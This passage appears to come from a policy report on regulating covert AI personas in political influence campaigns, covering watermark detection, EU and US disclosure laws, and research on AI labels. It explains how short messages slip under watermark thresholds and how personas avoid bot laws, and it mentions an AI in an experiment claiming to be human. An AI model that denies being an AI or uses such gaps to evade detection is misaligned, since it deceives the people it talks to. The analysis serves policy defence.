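Retyping does not necessarily remove a text watermark because the mark is in the choice of words. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words before the model writes each one. The model leans slightly towards the favoured words, and a detector that knows the rule counts them. If the rule favours half the vocabulary, the detector can calculate:

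score = (favoured words − half of all words) / (½ × √all words)

As an invented example, suppose 50% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in ordinary text are favoured, compared with 65% in watermarked text. In 200 tokens of watermarked text, the detector would find 130 favoured tokens instead of 100, for a score of 4.2. Ordinary text would reach that score about once in 90,000 tries. In 50 tokens, it would find about 32 or 33 instead of 25, for a score of 2.1, which ordinary text would reach about once in 60 tries. A service that checked millions of short messages would therefore wrongly flag many people.

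Short texts are therefore a weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters agreed on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If an AI persona kept its messages as short as a person's, they would fall well below that threshold.

Even a detectable mark has limited value to investigators. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, but the mark won't identify a person, organisation or conversation. It could show that Claude probably wrote a message, but not that two personas have the same operator. It would also appear in the messages of a recent immigrant who used Claude to improve their spelling and grammar, if the changes were extensive enough.

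Recipients usually don't see a hidden watermark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat would have to suspect the image and then find a detection tool to detect the mark.

It is also unclear who is liable if someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it, which Slaughter and May see as a difficult question. The person who removed the mark is an obvious candidate but may be the hardest to find.

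### The EU's rules on political adverts

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors and paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, however they are spread. Each advert must be labelled as political, name the sponsor and the organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor, and link to details such as the amount paid. In the three months before an election or referendum, firms generally may not sell such advertising to sponsors from outside the EU.

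These rules address the deception in an influence operation more directly than an AI label does. They apply whether a person or an AI wrote the advert, and they are not limited to public feeds, so they could cover a consultancy that sold political messages through business accounts on Viber. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt, which protects ordinary users but also gives operators a reason to make their personas look like ordinary users.

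Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU in autumn 2025 in response to the regulation, whose requirements Meta called unworkable. Honest campaigns lost a way to reach voters, while Doppelganger was still trying to buy adverts before Hungary's election in spring 2026. A complete ban simplifies enforcement because platforms no longer have to work out whether a political advert's sponsor is genuine. But they have to recognise the advert as political, which is harder with patriotic adverts like those of the network in France and Spain.

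### Bot and deepfake laws in the United States

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, comes closest to covering a political chatbot that poses as a person. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence a vote or sell something. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

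An AI persona could avoid liability under the law in several ways. The law applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover a private WhatsApp chat. An account counts as a bot only if nearly all its posts or actions are not the result of a person, which could exclude an account run by an employee who sends AI drafts. Prosecutors must also prove intent to deceive people about the content, which is difficult if the persona's claims are accurate.

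More than half of US states had laws on AI in election material by the end of 2025. Some require a label, and others ban certain deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election. Texas, for example, made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or affect the result. Such laws usually concern realistic images, audio or video, so they mostly don't apply to a persona that only sends text. A conversation that starts six months before the vote may also begin well before the period they cover.

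Rules that ban content also face First Amendment challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Laws that require a short disclosure are easier to defend in court than bans, but judges can still object to a label so large that it overwhelms the message.

### Who the rules can reach

Nobody running a covert operation will announce it because a statute says so. The useful targets are people and companies with a known address, income to lose and some control over a step in the funnel:

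| Step in the funnel | Who the law can bind | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| An advert that invites people to a channel | Advertising platform, agency | Check who is paying and publish the sponsor's name |
| A post by a paid influencer | Influencer, talent agency | Disclose the payment and the client |
| A chatbot that questions people who click | AI company, chatbot operator | Make the chatbot identify itself |
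| Bulk messages from a business account | Messaging company, firm that sells the access | Check the business and label its messages |
| A private chat with a persona | Sometimes an AI company | Stop its model from denying that it is an AI |

Before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, which carried them. The FCC needed no new AI law for either case, because existing caller ID rules already prohibited callers from deceptively using someone else's number and required carriers to vouch for callers accurately.

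Messaging companies could have a similar duty to vouch for business accounts. Viber's verification did not stop Ukrainian consultants from obtaining accounts under false pretences, and WhatsApp verified the fake *Animal Político*. The Forum recommends that services label messages from bots and business accounts, and ask users before adding them to groups. If companies were also held responsible for careless verification, they would have a financial reason to check applicants' documents.

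Influencers are harder to regulate because they may not know who is paying them. In September 2024 US prosecutors accused two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, of secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators for videos. According to the indictment, the supposed source of the commentators' money was a wealthy banker, "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. A rule requiring the commentators to name their sponsor would have put this invented name on their videos. Disclosure works only if someone checks the name, and an agency or payment firm is better placed to do that than an influencer.

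Of the parties that can be fined, AI companies have the most control over the private conversation. A provider could train its models never to deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks, even if a customer instructs them to. This would have stopped the AI in the WhatsApp experiment from claiming to be human. It would not affect operators who run an open model themselves.

### What labels do to readers

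Visible labels have modest effects that depend on the type of content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. About 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

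In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

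The difference probably arises because readers can judge an argument for paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but have to rely on the source of a headline about an event they did not see. If so, an AI label would help more against invented news in a Telegram channel than against an AI persona's political arguments. Labels also harm honest users by lowering trust in accurate AI-written news.

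Partial labelling may even help deceptive accounts. In experiments on fact-checking, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings more believable, an "implied truth effect". If honest organisations label their AI accounts and covert operators do not, users may take a missing label as a sign that they are talking to a person. Nobody has tested this in long private conversations, but the possibility is a reason not to advertise labels as a guarantee.

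### How often campaigns disclose

Even openly identified campaigns often don't disclose that they use AI. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a US research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI for the 2026 midterm elections. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

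The 70% figure shows how little disclosure happens when the rules differ between states and contain many exceptions. It is not a rate of lawbreaking, because some states have no disclosure law and many laws apply only to material that depicts a real person doing something they never did. A campaign that used AI to create a generic street scene may have had no duty to say so.

Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested AI disclaimers on political adverts in 2024 and found that they hurt the candidate who ran the advert, even when the advert attacked an opponent. A party that follows a disclosure rule may therefore lose support to one that ignores it, unless the penalty is large and likely enough to outweigh the advantage.

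These were public videos from campaigns with registered offices, so researchers could collect and compare them. They cannot count undisclosed personas in private chats in the same way. Article 50 has been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge whether chatbot providers comply, and compliance by covert operators will remain difficult to measure.

### Rules for a conversation that changes services

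Each existing rule covers only part of the path from an open platform to a private channel. An advert may have to name its sponsor, a chatbot may have to identify itself, and a channel on a very large platform may be covered by a risk assessment. When someone follows a link from one of these to the next, no rule requires the information from the earlier stage to be passed on.

A disclosure rule that covered the whole path from public platform to private chat would have to apply to the sponsor. Anyone who is paid to persuade people politically, or does so for a party or government, would have to name the client in the public invitation and the first private message, and again whenever the conversation moved to another app or a different account took over. In "Date Bait", a single notice on the chatbot's page would have been out of sight by the time the "mentor" asked for money.

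The same duty should apply whether a person or an AI writes the messages. Otherwise an operator could avoid it by hiring someone to click "send", as Article 50 may allow. The rule would also need to count everyone an operator contacts across all accounts and chats, so that 30,000 separate conversations would not each be treated as a small private matter.

Open platforms and messaging services would need duties that fit what each can see. The platform that carried the invitation to a private channel could keep a record of where it led and who paid for it, even after removing the advert, and tell people who had clicked if it later exposed the operation. For a broadcast channel, the messaging service could have a fixed time to examine the platform's evidence, hear from the channel's owner and, if the evidence held up, post a notice to followers. For an encrypted chat, it could show a warning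 about the account without reading any messages. Sending the evidence would need a clear legal basis because sharing data raises privacy and competition problems.

A disclosure duty could do harm if it covered everyone who organises politically. An activist in a repressive country may need a false name to stay out of prison, and a volunteer who messages neighbours on their own initiative has no client to disclose. Limiting the duty to paid work and to people acting for a party or government would protect most of them. The channel's owner should be able to appeal to someone independent before a notice goes up, except in urgent cases such as false voting instructions the day before an election.

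The rule would still miss an operator who uses bought accounts, an open model and a contractor in a country that won't enforce a fine. That operator can also ignore the duty to name the client. But the invitation has to reach strangers through some company's service, and the law can require that company to check who paid for the invitation.
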